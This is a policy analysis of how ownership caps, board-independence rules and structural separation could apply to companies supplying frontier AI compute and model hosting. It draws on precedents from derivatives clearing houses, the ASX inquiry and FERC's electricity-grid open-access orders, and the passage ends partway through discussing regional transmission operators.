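# Ownership caps and board independence rules for providers of frontier AI compute and model hosting

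## The companies that supply AI compute and hosting, and the rules on ownership and boards

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their developers train and run them in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. A small number of companies own most of those chips, and a few platforms give other businesses and the public access to the finished models. Two kinds of rule on corporate control could apply to these companies. An ownership cap limits the share of a company that one holder, or one class of holders, may own. A board independence rule reserves some or all board seats for directors who lack certain ties. Legislators and regulators have applied both to other infrastructure that whole industries depend on, such as electricity grids and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets.

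### From the chip to the user

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, a person types a request into ChatGPT, which passes it to one of OpenAI's models. The model runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Azure runs on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. These layers leave out the owner of the data center building, which is often a separate company. A campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI has its largest planned cluster, shows how many owners the chain can have.

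The chain starts with the chip supplier. Nvidia designed the chips at Abilene, and its chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Most of the remaining capacity comes from chips designed by Google and Amazon, which are both chip suppliers and cloud companies.

The data-centre owner provides land, buildings, power and cooling. At Abilene, the owner is a $15 billion joint venture between the developer Crusoe (2025), the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment platform Primary Digital Infrastructure. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development*, from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), describes eight buildings with 32 data halls and 300 megawatts of on-site generation. A single tenant, identified only as a Fortune 100 hyperscaler, has taken the whole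 campus on a long lease. Such an owner has most of its influence when it lets or sells the site. For example, Crusoe's expansion next door was at first meant for OpenAI and Oracle, then Nvidia and Meta reportedly took an interest, and Microsoft finally acquired it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026).

The cloud company installs chips in the building and rents out the computing capacity, as Oracle does at Abilene. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates from the pace of construction that the last two began operating by the start of November. The full campus would then have computing capacity equivalent to about 1.02 million Nvidia H100 chips, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

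OpenAI uses that capacity but owns none of the chips. This is the usual arrangement for labs without a large parent company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to the high initial cost of data centres and to economies of scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute that leading labs used at the end of 2025: about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's lab and 0.6 million at the lab that now belongs to SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. The labs at Google and Meta mainly use their parents' chips. SpaceX has begun to rent capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own.

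At the end of the chain, a model host makes the model available in one of two ways. It can run the model itself and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which connects one program to another. Or it can operate a model hub, from which developers download the model's files to run or modify on machines of their choice. A host that offers only an API can cut a customer off at any time, but copies downloaded from a hub keep working even after the hub removes the file. Labs usually run APIs for their own models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the hyperscalers' clouds host models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as models whose files anyone can download.

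Any rule for this industry has to specify which of these companies it covers. Heim and colleagues include firms that keep their capacity for themselves as compute providers, because a company could otherwise escape regulation by classing its own lab's use as internal. They exclude services that offer only ready-made models. Here, the term means only companies that rent out chips. That definition covers Oracle at Abilene but would miss most of what Meta owns, since Meta has no cloud division. It also excludes model hosts, which would need a separate rule or go uncovered.

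### Market shares

The most recent count of the cloud market comes from the firm Synergy Research Group and covers the third quarter of 2026. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) report these shares of worldwide revenue:

| Company | Share, Q3 2026 | Change on the year, in percentage points |
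|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | −3 |
| Microsoft | 19% | −1 |
| Google | 16% | +3 |
| Oracle | 4% | +1 |
| Alibaba | 4% | not reported |
| SpaceX | about 3% | new to the top ten |
| CoreWeave | 2% | not reported |
| Anthropic | 2% | new to the top ten |

The market was worth $167.7 billion in the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. Older figures still in circulation, 29% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google, match those that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) published for the third quarter of 2025, when the three together had 63%. Their combined share has since fallen to about 61%, while Google has gained on the other two. Anthropic is in the table for the parts of its business that Synergy classes as a cloud platform, and OpenAI has about 1% on the same basis. A lab can therefore be both a large customer of the cloud companies and their competitor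 in the same statistics.

This concentration is high but not unusual. Asad Ramzanali, director of AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre, compares it with other American industries in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025). He puts the combined market share of the three largest companies at 68% in fixed broadband, 63% in airlines and 35% in commercial banking.

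Synergy's figures cover all cloud services, of which AI-specific services make up only about a third, and omit chips that companies use for their own purposes. Ownership was more concentrated when measured by AI chip capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts Google first, thanks to the chips Google designs itself. These estimates reflect who controls the hardware in practice, not strict legal ownership, and Epoch AI warns that developers or outside investors may own part of the capacity it attributes to a technology company. A regulator enforcing an ownership cap would have to determine who legally owns that capacity.

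Amazon's 26% is its share of market sales. An ownership cap would limit how much of Amazon's stock any one investor could hold, so Amazon could comply without losing any customers.

### Ownership caps

An ownership cap must specify a percentage and what it measures, usually shares or votes. The choice can make a large difference. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 15 with ten votes each, and other investors hold 85 with one vote each. The founder has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%. A 20% cap on shares would not affect this founder, but a 20% cap on votes would end the founder's control of the company.

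The rule must also specify whose holdings count toward the cap. A single-holder cap limits each investor separately, while an aggregate cap limits the combined holdings of a whole class, such as all foreigners or all customers of the company. Under a single-holder cap of 10% alone, six customers with 9% each could together own 54%. An aggregate cap of 40% on customers would prevent that, even if the six had not coordinated.

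Investors can get around an ownership cap by each staying under the limit and agreeing to vote as a block, or by spreading one stake over subsidiaries and funds. A well-drafted cap includes rules on acting together, which treat such holders as one and add up their stakes. A written voting agreement is easy to identify, but an informal understanding between two investment funds is much harder for a regulator to prove.

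In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026), an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Ramzanali suggests a 25% threshold for foreign companies' ownership, profits or board control in American cloud providers. Including profits and board control closes some routes around an ownership cap. Ramzanali does not specify whether the threshold would apply to each foreign company or to all of them together. A provider with four foreign investors at 20% each would pass under the first reading and fail under the second.

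No known law caps domestic investors' stakes in an AI compute provider, although a recent or local statute may do so. Ramzanali wrote in the same essay that policymakers had so far failed to regulate the cloud industry. The federal legislation he proposes would limit foreign but not domestic ownership.

### Independent directors

A company's board appoints the chief executive and approves the largest investments and contracts. An independent director is a member of that board without disqualifying ties, and the word means little until a rule names the ties. Four kinds matter for infrastructure:

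- Independence of management rules out the company's executives and, as a rule, people who recently worked for them.
- Independence of owners rules out the employees and nominees of large shareholders.
- Independence of users rules out people who work for the company's customers or have a financial interest in them.
- Independence of a foreign parent rules out people whom the parent employs or can instruct.

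A director can pass one of these tests and fail another. A retired executive of an AI lab may have no connection with the managers or shareholders of a cloud company and still own stock in one of its largest customers. Ramzanali would require directors at major American cloud providers to be American citizens. This is a weaker test than independence from a foreign parent, since an American citizen can work for the parent for an entire career.

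How independent directors are appointed matters as much as the test of their independence. Shareholders normally elect the board, so an investor with most of the votes can choose which independent people sit on it and replace them at a later election. A rule can counter this by letting a committee, a regulator or the minority shareholders make the nominations. Even then, ordinary company law requires directors to be loyal to the company, so a director with no ties to any customer may still vote to raise prices or turn a customer away if that serves the company's interest.

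### Four problems of control

Legislators have turned to ownership and board rules for several different reasons, and a rule that solves one problem may do nothing about another.

**A user or rival controls the facility.** If one AI lab bought a controlling stake in a cloud company that its competitors also rent from, it could learn how much capacity they had ordered and reserve the next building for itself. A single-holder cap keeps any one lab from gaining control, and an aggregate cap on users stops several labs from jointly shutting out the rest. Directors independent of users can then set prices and allocate scarce capacity. But in many existing AI shareholdings, the supplier owns part of its customer, and a cap on customers' stakes in suppliers would not affect these. Ramzanali's essay lists Microsoft as a large investor in OpenAI, all three hyperscalers as investors in Anthropic, and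 Nvidia as an investor in the cloud company CoreWeave. The cap would cover stakes like the one OpenAI plans to acquire in the chip designer AMD, which the essay also mentions.

A foreign government might use its influence over a provider to obtain data or interrupt service. Caps on foreign shareholdings and directors independent of a foreign parent both address this risk. Ramzanali points out that the United States already restricts foreign ownership of banks, broadcasters, airlines and nuclear plants. Foreign control is the power of a foreign person or state to decide a company's important matters by any means, and shares are only one source of it. A provider with no foreign shareholders may depend on software that a foreign supplier can withdraw, and the supplier's government may be able to order the withdrawal. A share cap does not remove that dependence, so rules against foreign control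 often have to cover contracts and technology as well.

When one founder controls a provider, a single person can decide who gets access to infrastructure that many others need. A cap on votes addresses this directly. Directors independent of both management and the founder are a milder remedy, because they can question or delay a decision, but the founder can still vote them out at the next election.

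**Hyperscalers also compete with their customers.** They rent chips to AI labs, supply labs of their own and use chips in their own products. When chips are scarce, each use leaves fewer for the others. Ramzanali describes their parent companies as suppliers, customers, competitors and investors of the same firms. An ownership cap doesn't address this conflict because it lies within the company. If no investor held more than 1% of Amazon, Amazon would still run a cloud service and develop AI models that compete with those of its cloud customers. Independent directors help little, since what is good for Amazon as a whole may be bad for those customers.

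The remedy for this last problem is structural separation, a ban on one company owning both lines of business. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, barred American railways from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake. They propose a similar separation between cloud computing and the layers above it, and Ramzanali has drafted a bill on that principle. Their main practical argument is that a regulator can easily see whether a company owns a forbidden business, whereas detecting favouritism means auditing prices and service, or relying on customers who may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. They also accept that chips and cloud services may work better under one owner, in which case the rule would separate both from the layers above.

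Separation removes the motive to favour an affiliated business, but Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that a separated cloud company could still choose its customers and charge some far more than others. They would therefore combine separation with a non-discrimination rule, which requires a provider to treat similar customers alike, and with open access, a form of the duty to serve every customer who meets published conditions. Both regulate how a company treats its customers, regardless of who owns it or sits on its board.

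## Clearing houses and exchanges: capped shareholdings and independent directors

Clearing houses are a close precedent for users controlling a facility that their rivals need, because their largest customers have often also been their shareholders. In 2010, American regulators proposed capping those customers' shareholdings and reserving over a third of board seats for outsiders. The caps never took effect, but rules on boards and on admission to membership did.

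### How a clearing house works

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial contract. Suppose one bank agrees to pay another if interest rates rise. Once a clearing house accepts the trade, it becomes the counterparty to both banks, so neither depends on the other's solvency. Only clearing members deal with the clearing house directly, and everyone else must pay a member to clear their trades.

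Each member deposits collateral, called margin, against its own trades and pays into a default fund that all members share. Suppose ten members have each paid $100 million into the fund, and one of them fails with a loss of $400 million. Its margin covers $250 million, and its own payment to the fund covers another $100 million. The other nine members bear the remaining $50 million, or about $5.6 million each.

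Members therefore have good reason to keep out weak firms and hard-to-price contracts. They also gain from each sound new member, since an eleventh would have reduced the loss to $5 million each. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American derivatives markets, wrote in *Requirements for Derivatives Clearing Organizations, Designated Contract Markets, and Swap Execution Facilities* (2010) that these incentives had worked well for futures. In its experience, members watched risk closely and had little reason to turn away qualified firms or new contracts.

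A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. In 2010 most swaps, by contrast, were private deals between a large bank and its customer. Customers could not easily compare prices, so the banks could keep a wide gap between what they paid and what they charged. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required many swaps to go through a clearing house, and required those swaps to trade on an exchange or similar platform if one listed them. A swap might therefore stay private if a clearing house judged it too risky to clear. The CFTC had the final decision but expected to consider the clearing house's assessment.

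A few large banks that controlled a clearing house could use it to protect their private business. They could also set membership criteria that only firms of their size could meet, which would force smaller dealers to clear through them. The CFTC also warned that a clearing house dominated by one member might relax its risk standards for that member and tighten them for everyone else.

The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) heard both sides at a round table in August 2010. Jason Kastner of the Swaps and Derivatives Market Association described a firm that cleared 13% of the business at a large Chicago exchange, yet the exchange's risk committee refused to let it clear swaps. He argued that a committee could always cite financial stability to refuse or delay an application. James Hill of Morgan Stanley, giving the large banks' view, argued that a member must absorb losses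 and take over a failed member's swaps at the worst possible moment, so a clearing house that admits firms unable to do this will run short of capital in a crisis. Both arguments are sound, and the same capital requirement can protect a clearing house and shut out a competitor. An outsider can't tell which it mainly does without knowing the actual risks.

### The CFTC's ownership caps

Stephen Lynch, a member of the House of Representatives, wanted the Dodd-Frank Act to limit large financial firms to a combined 20% of a clearing house. He told the House that five banks owned 95% of the country's clearing houses. That figure is hard to reconcile with the CFTC's description of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's clearing house, which belonged to a listed company with dispersed shareholders. Five banks did hold about 97% of the derivatives at American commercial banks in mid-2009, by face value,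 but that doesn't measure ownership of clearing houses. The final Act let the regulators decide whether to set numerical limits. Both agencies decided to propose them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conflicts of Interest in Derivatives Clearing*.

Under the CFTC's rule text, a clearing house could choose between two sets of limits. Exchanges and swap trading platforms had a single, simpler limit.

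| Facility | Cap on one holder | Aggregate cap |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing house, 20/40 option | 20% for each member | 40% for all large financial firms together |
| Clearing house, 5% option | 5% for each member or large financial firm | none |
| Exchange or swap trading platform | 20% for each member | none |

"Large financial firms" here means those listed in the Act: bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, other financial companies supervised by the Federal Reserve, affiliates of either, swap dealers, and other major participants in the swap market. These firms counted toward the 40% even if they were not clearing members.

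The drafters tried to block the usual ways around a cap. Each percentage applied to every class of voting shares and to votes, including those a holder controlled through a proxy or shareholder agreement. A member's stake included the stakes of its affiliates, directors and employees, and of certain relatives living with them. The caps also applied to the clearing house's parent company. If a holder exceeded a limit, the clearing house had to ignore the excess votes and buy back the excess shares. Non-voting shares remained uncapped. Heather Slavkin of the trade union federation AFL-CIO criticised this at the round table, arguing that a company listens to a large investor whether or not the investor can vote.

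The CFTC chose 20% because economic research suggested that a stake of that size can be enough to control a company whose other shares are widely held. The studies it cited are mostly about ordinary companies, including business groups in Korea and Hong Kong, so they offer only indirect evidence about clearing houses. It set the aggregate cap higher because it assumed that controlling a clearing house with a few large owners takes more than 20%. At 40%, the banks could contribute capital and expertise and still lack a majority. But they could win a vote if enough other shareholders stayed away. If only 70% of the shares were voted, for example, the banks would have 57% of the votes. The 20/40 option therefore required any resolution on which the banks could vote to win a majority of all outstanding shares, not just of those voted.

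The 5% option had a larger gap because it set no aggregate cap, so twenty banks with 5% each could own the whole clearing house. The CFTC reasoned that no 5% holder could exert undue influence, and the rule text counted voting agreements toward the limit. But a clearing house that wanted to keep its bank owners could avoid the 40% cap by choosing the 5% option.

LCH.Clearnet, a clearing group in London, already had a cap of this size. Its chief executive, Roger Liddell, told the round table that a 5% limit on votes had removed any reason to build up a larger stake. But shareholders can remove a cap that exists only in the company's own rules, as this one did, and the London Stock Exchange bought a majority of LCH.Clearnet in 2013.

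### Public directors

The CFTC proposed the caps to strengthen its board rules, since a bank with a large stake could help choose the independent directors. Under the proposal, at least 35% of directors, and no fewer than two, would have to be "public directors" with no material relationship to the clearing house or exchange. The board itself would decide whether a candidate met this test and would have to review its finding every year.

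The rule text disqualified employees of the clearing house and its affiliates, and employees and directors of its members, from serving as public directors. It also disqualified anyone whose firm received more than $100,000 a year from the clearing house or its members for legal, accounting or consulting services. The same ties disqualified a candidate if they had existed within the past year or if a close relative had them. These tests cover independence from management and users, but they cover independence from owners less completely because they leave out investors that are neither a parent company nor a member. An employee of such an investor could become a public director unless the board judged the tie material.

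A 35% quota leaves the public directors in the minority. On a board of twelve there would be five of them, and the other seven could outvote them every time. The CFTC asked for comments on raising the quota to 51%, and it proposed more weight for public directors in the committees where conflicts were most likely:

- On the nominating committee, which selects candidates for the board, public directors would have a majority and the chair.
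- The risk committee would set membership criteria, decide on applications and choose which contracts to clear. It would need 35% public directors, one of them as chair, and 10% representatives of the members' customers.

Clearing members could fill the remaining seats on the risk committee. A ten-seat committee would then have four public directors, one customer and five clearing members, who could block a proposal but would need one more vote to pass one. Customers had a place because they benefit when more clearing members compete for their business. The full board, with its majority of non-public directors, could still overrule the committee.

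### The objections to the caps

Jill Sommers, a CFTC commissioner, voted against the proposal. The CFTC had not proposed an aggregate cap for exchanges because banks were the most likely investors in new trading platforms, and she argued that this was even more true of new clearing houses. Some recent entrants might have to close if they could not raise enough non-voting capital during the two-year transition. The cap, which was meant to open the market, could then leave customers with fewer clearing houses. She thought strong board rules and the CFTC's power to decide which swaps had to be cleared would be enough.

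Her colleague Scott O'Malia supported the proposal but had doubts about the caps. The Act already required clearing houses to give fair and open access, and he expected that duty to help excluded firms more than a limit on shareholdings would. He also warned against diverging from Europe. In September 2010, the European Commission had rejected ownership limits in its own draft because it believed board rules would deal with conflicts more effectively. The draft let regulators refuse or withdraw a clearing house's authorisation if its shareholders were unsuitable. Regulators can use such a power against the particular owner who concerns them, but they have to make a case each time, whereas a cap applies automatically.

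Michael Greenberger, a law professor at the University of Maryland, took the opposite view at the round table. He did not believe balanced boards would protect open access as long as the banks could own the clearing houses.

The CFTC restated the caps and the board quota in a further proposal in January 2011 but never adopted the caps. A later CFTC statement records the withdrawal of the conflict-of-interest proposal, which it dates to 2011. The SEC (2022) withdrew the part of its October 2010 proposal that covered clearing agencies and proposed new board rules instead. It is unclear which objection was decisive. Sommers's point about start-ups was a strong one for a new market, but it does not justify exempting an established clearing house. The CFTC could also have addressed it with the temporary waivers already in the proposal.

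### The SEC's rule on clearing-agency boards

The SEC adopted Rule 17ad-25 in November 2023, partly under the section of the Dodd-Frank Act that had led to its 2010 proposal. The rule applies to clearing agencies registered with the SEC, which handle trades in shares, bonds and other securities. It does not cap ownership. Its main requirement, according to an SEC summary, is that a majority of directors must be independent, or at least 34% if the agency's participants directly or indirectly hold most of the voting rights.

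An independent director under this rule has no material relationship with the clearing agency or its affiliates, and relationships from the past year count. A relationship is material if it could reasonably affect the director's judgement, such as being paid by the agency for anything other than board service. The CFTC's 2010 definition also expressly excluded employees of any member, which more clearly guarantees independence from users. Independent directors must make up a majority of the clearing agency's nominating committee, and its risk committee must include representatives of owners and participants.

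The exception for user-owned agencies covers some of the most important ones. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, whose subsidiaries clear most American share trades, belongs to the firms that use it. On a board of twelve, the rule would require seven independent directors at an agency with outside owners but only five at one whose users hold most of the votes. One argument for the exception is that participants bear the losses when another participant fails, so they have a claim to decide how much risk to accept. But it also guarantees independent directors the smallest share of the board at agencies where users have the most power over admission. A similar exception for compute providers would require fewer independent directors where labs jointly held most of the votes than where they owned nothing.

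The SEC gave companies 24 months after publication to comply with the independence requirements, twice as long as for the rest of the rule. This left them time to find suitable directors.

### Rules on admission

Membership rules address exclusion directly, whoever owns the clearing house. American law requires clearing houses that the CFTC regulates to have admission standards that are "objective, publicly disclosed, and permit fair and open access" (quoted in the CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations*, 2026). Principle 18 of the international principles for financial market infrastructures, issued by central banks and securities regulators in 2012, similarly calls for published, risk-based criteria that restrict access no more than sound risk control requires.

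Published criteria alone would not have solved Kastner's problem, because a clearing house could publish a capital requirement of several billion dollars, apply it equally to every applicant and still admit only the largest banks. The CFTC addressed this in 2011 by barring clearing houses from requiring more than $50 million in capital from a firm that wants to clear swaps. Clearing houses also may no longer require members to be swap dealers or to have a swap portfolio of a certain size. They can still limit how much risk a small member takes on and demand more margin from it, so a smaller firm can join without exposing the other members to positions it cannot support.

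An applicant also needs a way to appeal a refusal. Under the Securities Exchange Act, a registered clearing agency that refuses an applicant must notify its regulator, and the applicant can ask the regulator to review the refusal. If it lacks proper grounds or unnecessarily burdens competition, the regulator can overturn it and order the agency to admit the firm. European law requires a clearing house to give written reasons, based on a risk analysis, when it turns down an applicant who meets its criteria.

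The CFTC's 2010 proposal would have come close to imposing a duty to serve on exchanges and swap trading platforms. A committee with 35% public directors would have set their membership standards and heard appeals, and it could not have upheld a refusal if the applicant met those standards. Such a rule works best where the reviewer can measure capital, collateral and past losses. An AI provider's fear of misuse may be harder to measure.

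### The conflict inside ASX

Australia adopted an ownership cap for ASX, its main stock exchange operator, which processes most share trades and runs all of its own clearing and settlement services. Australian company law has long barred any one holder from having more than 15% of the votes in ASX without government approval, although recent amendments may have changed the threshold. Without that approval, a bank or broker could not take over a facility that its competitors also use.

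The limit applies to ASX Limited, the listed parent, but its subsidiaries do the clearing and settlement. The *Market licensees and clearing and settlement facility licensees assessment report* from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, lists four that hold licences: ASX Clear, ASX Settlement, ASX Clear (Futures) and Austraclear. Each subsidiary has a single owner, however widely the parent's shares are held.

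ASIC started an inquiry in 2025 after repeated failures at ASX, which had abandoned a replacement for its share settlement system in 2022 and written off about A$250 million. The interim report, ASIC's *Inquiry into ASX Group* (2025), says an outside panel conducted more than 140 interviews. Finance Magnates' *ASX Faces $150M Capital Charge After Scathing Inquiry Finds Years of Neglect* reports that the panel thought financial objectives had heavily influenced decisions for 20 years and weakened critical infrastructure. The panel also found that the clearing and settlement boards were not independent enough of ASX Limited's commercial pressures. The final report confirmed the main conclusions, which Reuters' *Australia's regulator flags governance, risk failures at ASX in final report* (2026) summarises as ASX having compromised the resilience of its infrastructure to deliver high returns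 to shareholders.

The 15% limit could not have prevented this. It keeps one shareholder from putting its own interests ahead of everyone else's, but at ASX all the shareholders benefited from high dividends, while users bore much of the risk of an outage.

In December 2025, ASX agreed to make the boards of its clearing and settlement subsidiaries more independent, and ASIC required it to hold an extra A$150 million in capital until it had carried out the agreed reforms (ASIC, 2025). Three directors of ASX Limited left the subsidiaries' boards in February 2026, and ASIC (2026) reports that these boards now consist only of independent directors. ASX also cut its dividend from 85% to 75% of underlying profit. FTF News' *A Tough Rebuke Spurs a Reset for ASX* reports that ASX has appointed a new managing director for clearing and settlement and is separating these operations further from its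 other businesses. It is too early to tell whether the new boards will spend more on resilience. ASX Limited still owns the subsidiaries and can ordinarily replace their directors.

### Facilities that own their users

A related conflict of interest now arises in the United States, where some clearing houses and exchanges belong to the same group as firms that trade or clear on them. Five of the 24 clearing houses registered with the CFTC have an affiliated clearing member. In August 2026, the CFTC proposed rules for these groups that would make its long-standing guidance on exchange boards binding, including the 35% quota of public directors. Most exchanges already follow this guidance, and the CFTC's preliminary view is that it has reduced conflicts of interest. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Withdraws Governance Proposal for DCMs and SEFs* reports that the agency had withdrawn a March 2024 governance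 proposal because many exchanges already had such standards.

The proposal is strictest on affiliates that trade for their own account on the group's exchange. *CFTC Proposes Comprehensive Conflicts of Interest Rules for Vertically Integrated Market Structures* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026) describes a general ban on such trading, with an exception for market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. The exchange would have to fill everyone else's orders at the same price before an affiliated market maker's, even if the affiliate's had arrived earlier. An independent third party would monitor the arrangement and certify each year that the affiliate met the conditions. A comparable rule for a cloud company would require it to serve outside customers before its own AI lab when chips were scarce.

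The CFTC proposed less for clearing houses. A clearing house with an affiliated member would have to disclose the relationship and adopt procedures for managing conflicts, and the accompanying guidance would call for separate staff, systems and offices. Larsen and colleagues note that the CFTC considered structural separation, limits on the affiliate's volume and a requirement to use up the affiliate's default fund contributions before other members bear losses. It proposed none of these but asked for comments on each by 5 October 2026.

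## Electricity grids: separating the network from those who compete on it

Many electricity companies have owned both high-voltage lines and some of the power stations that compete to use them. Such a company sets the terms on which its rivals do business. Since the 1990s, regulators in the United States and the European Union have tried several remedies, from requiring equal terms for rivals to banning companies from owning both lines and power stations.

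### Why a line owner favours its own power stations

Building a second set of high-voltage lines next to the first is usually wasteful, so most power stations depend on one network to carry their output. Suppose a town can buy power from an independent station for $40 per megawatt-hour, including a $5 fee for the lines. The network's owner also runs a station, which produces power for $35 and sells it for $50. If the owner carries the rival's power, it earns the $5 fee. If it declares the line full, it sells its own power and earns $15, and the town pays $10 more. A regulator sets the fee, so the owner can't raise it, but it can still profit from refusing or delaying access.

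American utilities had this power over large areas. Peskoe (2021) argues in *Is the Utility Transmission Syndicate Forever?* that private utilities used their lines to exploit nearby non-profit utilities and made collusive agreements with one another that obstructed competition.

### Open-access tariffs

Before 1996, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, could order a utility to carry a particular customer's power, but each customer had to apply separately. FERC's *Order No. 888* (1996) required every utility under the commission's jurisdiction that owned interstate lines to file a tariff, a published set of terms for using them. Any eligible wholesale buyer or seller could then obtain service on those terms.

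The order also required the utility, when using its own lines for wholesale trade, to follow the same tariff as everyone else, price power and transmission separately, and rely on the same electronic information system as its customers. A companion order, No. 889, barred employees who sold power from getting network information before their competitors did. Under this approach, which FERC called functional unbundling, different staff run the two businesses but one company still owns both.

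Some participants wanted FERC to make utilities sell their power stations or hand their lines to independent operators. FERC's *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1997) rejected both as unnecessary at that stage. It forecast that open access would save $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion a year.

New competitors entered the market. FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), or Order 2000, reports that companies had proposed or begun building about 30,000 megawatts of power stations in the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada, almost all of them independent of the utilities. Sales by power traders rose from 1.8 million megawatt-hours in the first quarter of 1995 to over 400 million in the first quarter of 1999, although traders resold much of that power more than once.

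Customers still complained of unfair treatment, and Order 2000 records several of their accounts:

- Clarksdale, a city with its own electricity service, tried to buy 20 megawatts in July 1999. The utility Entergy reported that the line had no spare capacity. Clarksdale complained, and the next day Entergy listed 1,700 megawatts, but by then the seller had found another buyer.
- AMP-Ohio, a buyer of wholesale power, could not move electricity from the network of the utility AEP to that of its neighbour FirstEnergy. It had to buy from FirstEnergy at $4,000 per megawatt-hour. Both utilities had reported zero spare capacity for the same hour, which AMP-Ohio thought impossible because flows in opposite directions should cancel out.
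- An Indiana power agency learned that AEP had ordered cuts to deliveries seven minutes after the order took effect. It bought emergency power from AEP at $100 when the market price was $35.

Some of these refusals may have had technical causes. In another case, FERC found that the utility Niagara Mohawk had broken the rules to favour its own trading business. FERC noted that customers were reluctant to complain because they feared retaliation, proceedings were slow and expensive, and no later ruling could recover a lost short-term sale.

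Order 888 also left a large exemption for utilities, which did not have to use the open tariff when they carried power to their own retail customers. The energy trader Enron and two other companies argued that utilities could reserve a line for those customers, import cheap power over it and then sell the power elsewhere. A cloud company with a similar exemption could reserve scarce chips for its own office software and later give them to its AI lab.

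By 1999 FERC thought that rules of conduct for integrated companies required too much policing, because it would have to investigate "who spoke to whom in the company cafeteria".

### Independent operators and limits on their owners

Order 2000 encouraged utilities to place their lines under regional transmission organisations, independent bodies that each run the network over a wide area. Utilities that joined could still own their lines but had to give up control of them. Joining was voluntary, but a utility that did not propose to join had to explain what prevented it.

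A regional operator has more power over access than a regulator who investigates complaints. eCFR's *Regional Transmission Organizations* sets out the regulation in force in August 2026, which gives the operator sole authority to approve or deny requests to use the lines. The operator also calculates spare capacity itself, reviews requests for new connections and plans new lines. Under this system, Entergy could not have used its own figures to turn Clarksdale away.

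An operator must meet three conditions to count as independent. The operator, its employees and its independent directors must not have a financial interest in any market participant. No participant or class of participants may control the operator's decisions. The operator must also have its own authority to propose the rates and terms of transmission service.

A market participant is mainly a company that sells or brokers electricity, or supplies services that help the operator keep the grid stable. FERC first proposed to include buyers, but that definition, read literally, would have covered every household. FERC can still count a particular buyer as a market participant if the operator's decisions would significantly affect that buyer's interests. A similar rule for AI compute would apply mainly through this exception, because the labs that most need access to compute are buyers.

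FERC allowed for-profit operators that owned the lines, and utilities might want shares in them. A participant could hold up to 5% of an operator's votes without individual review, and FERC would review larger stakes case by case. The benchmark for the combined stake of a whole class of participants, such as all power producers, was 15%, which FERC could vary according to the facts. Participants had to give up all voting stakes within five years of the operator's approval unless FERC granted an extension.

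The original proposal capped each participant at 1% and set no figure for a class. FERC adopted 5% partly because securities and communications regulators already used it to identify influential shareholders. FERC normally presumed control only from 10%, but it chose a lower figure here because participants with similar interests might vote as a bloc. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents private utilities, replied that such coalitions would be fragile and short-lived. A group of utilities that depended on other companies' lines wanted a firm 5% ceiling and a class limit of 10%. FERC (2000) kept its figures and its deadline because it believed that only ending voting stakes could secure independence over the long term.

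FERC conceded the five-year period, rather than imposing a simpler immediate ban, to get operators started. It was relying on utilities to give up their lines voluntarily, and many warned that an outright sale would trigger large capital gains taxes. By contrast, the CFTC's proposed 40% limit on large financial firms at clearing houses would have let those firms keep their votes indefinitely.

FERC set no percentage limit or deadline for stakes without control, which it calls passive. The operator had to prove that passive owners had given up control of operations and investment. FERC would ask who could appoint and remove directors, whether the operator could raise money without its passive owners, and whether those owners received information that other users did not. Outside auditors would check the arrangement after two years and then every three years, and could report to FERC without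 the operator's consent.

Opponents of passive ownership thought FERC would spend years arguing over how passive each owner was. The utility Duke, for example, wanted passive owners to have a say in mergers, asset sales and the choice of managers. England and Wales had already tried passive ownership. After privatisation in 1990, regional electricity companies owned the National Grid Company but could not take part in its daily management, and they later had to sell their stakes. The American regulation itself requires audits, but the 5% and 15% figures appear only in FERC's orders.

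By the end of 1999, FERC had approved five independent operators, some conditionally, and all were non-profits. Such operators typically have no shares, so their independence depends on their boards and committees.

### Members' influence over independent operators

Four of the five operators gave an independent board the final decision and let committees of market participants advise it. FERC rejected the first plans for New England and New York because utilities that owned both lines and power stations would have had too many votes on the committees. California put representatives of market participants on the board itself. Its operator defended this by pointing out that no single class of participants could block a decision and no two classes could pass one on their own. The state replaced that board with the governor's appointees in 2001, during a power crisis.

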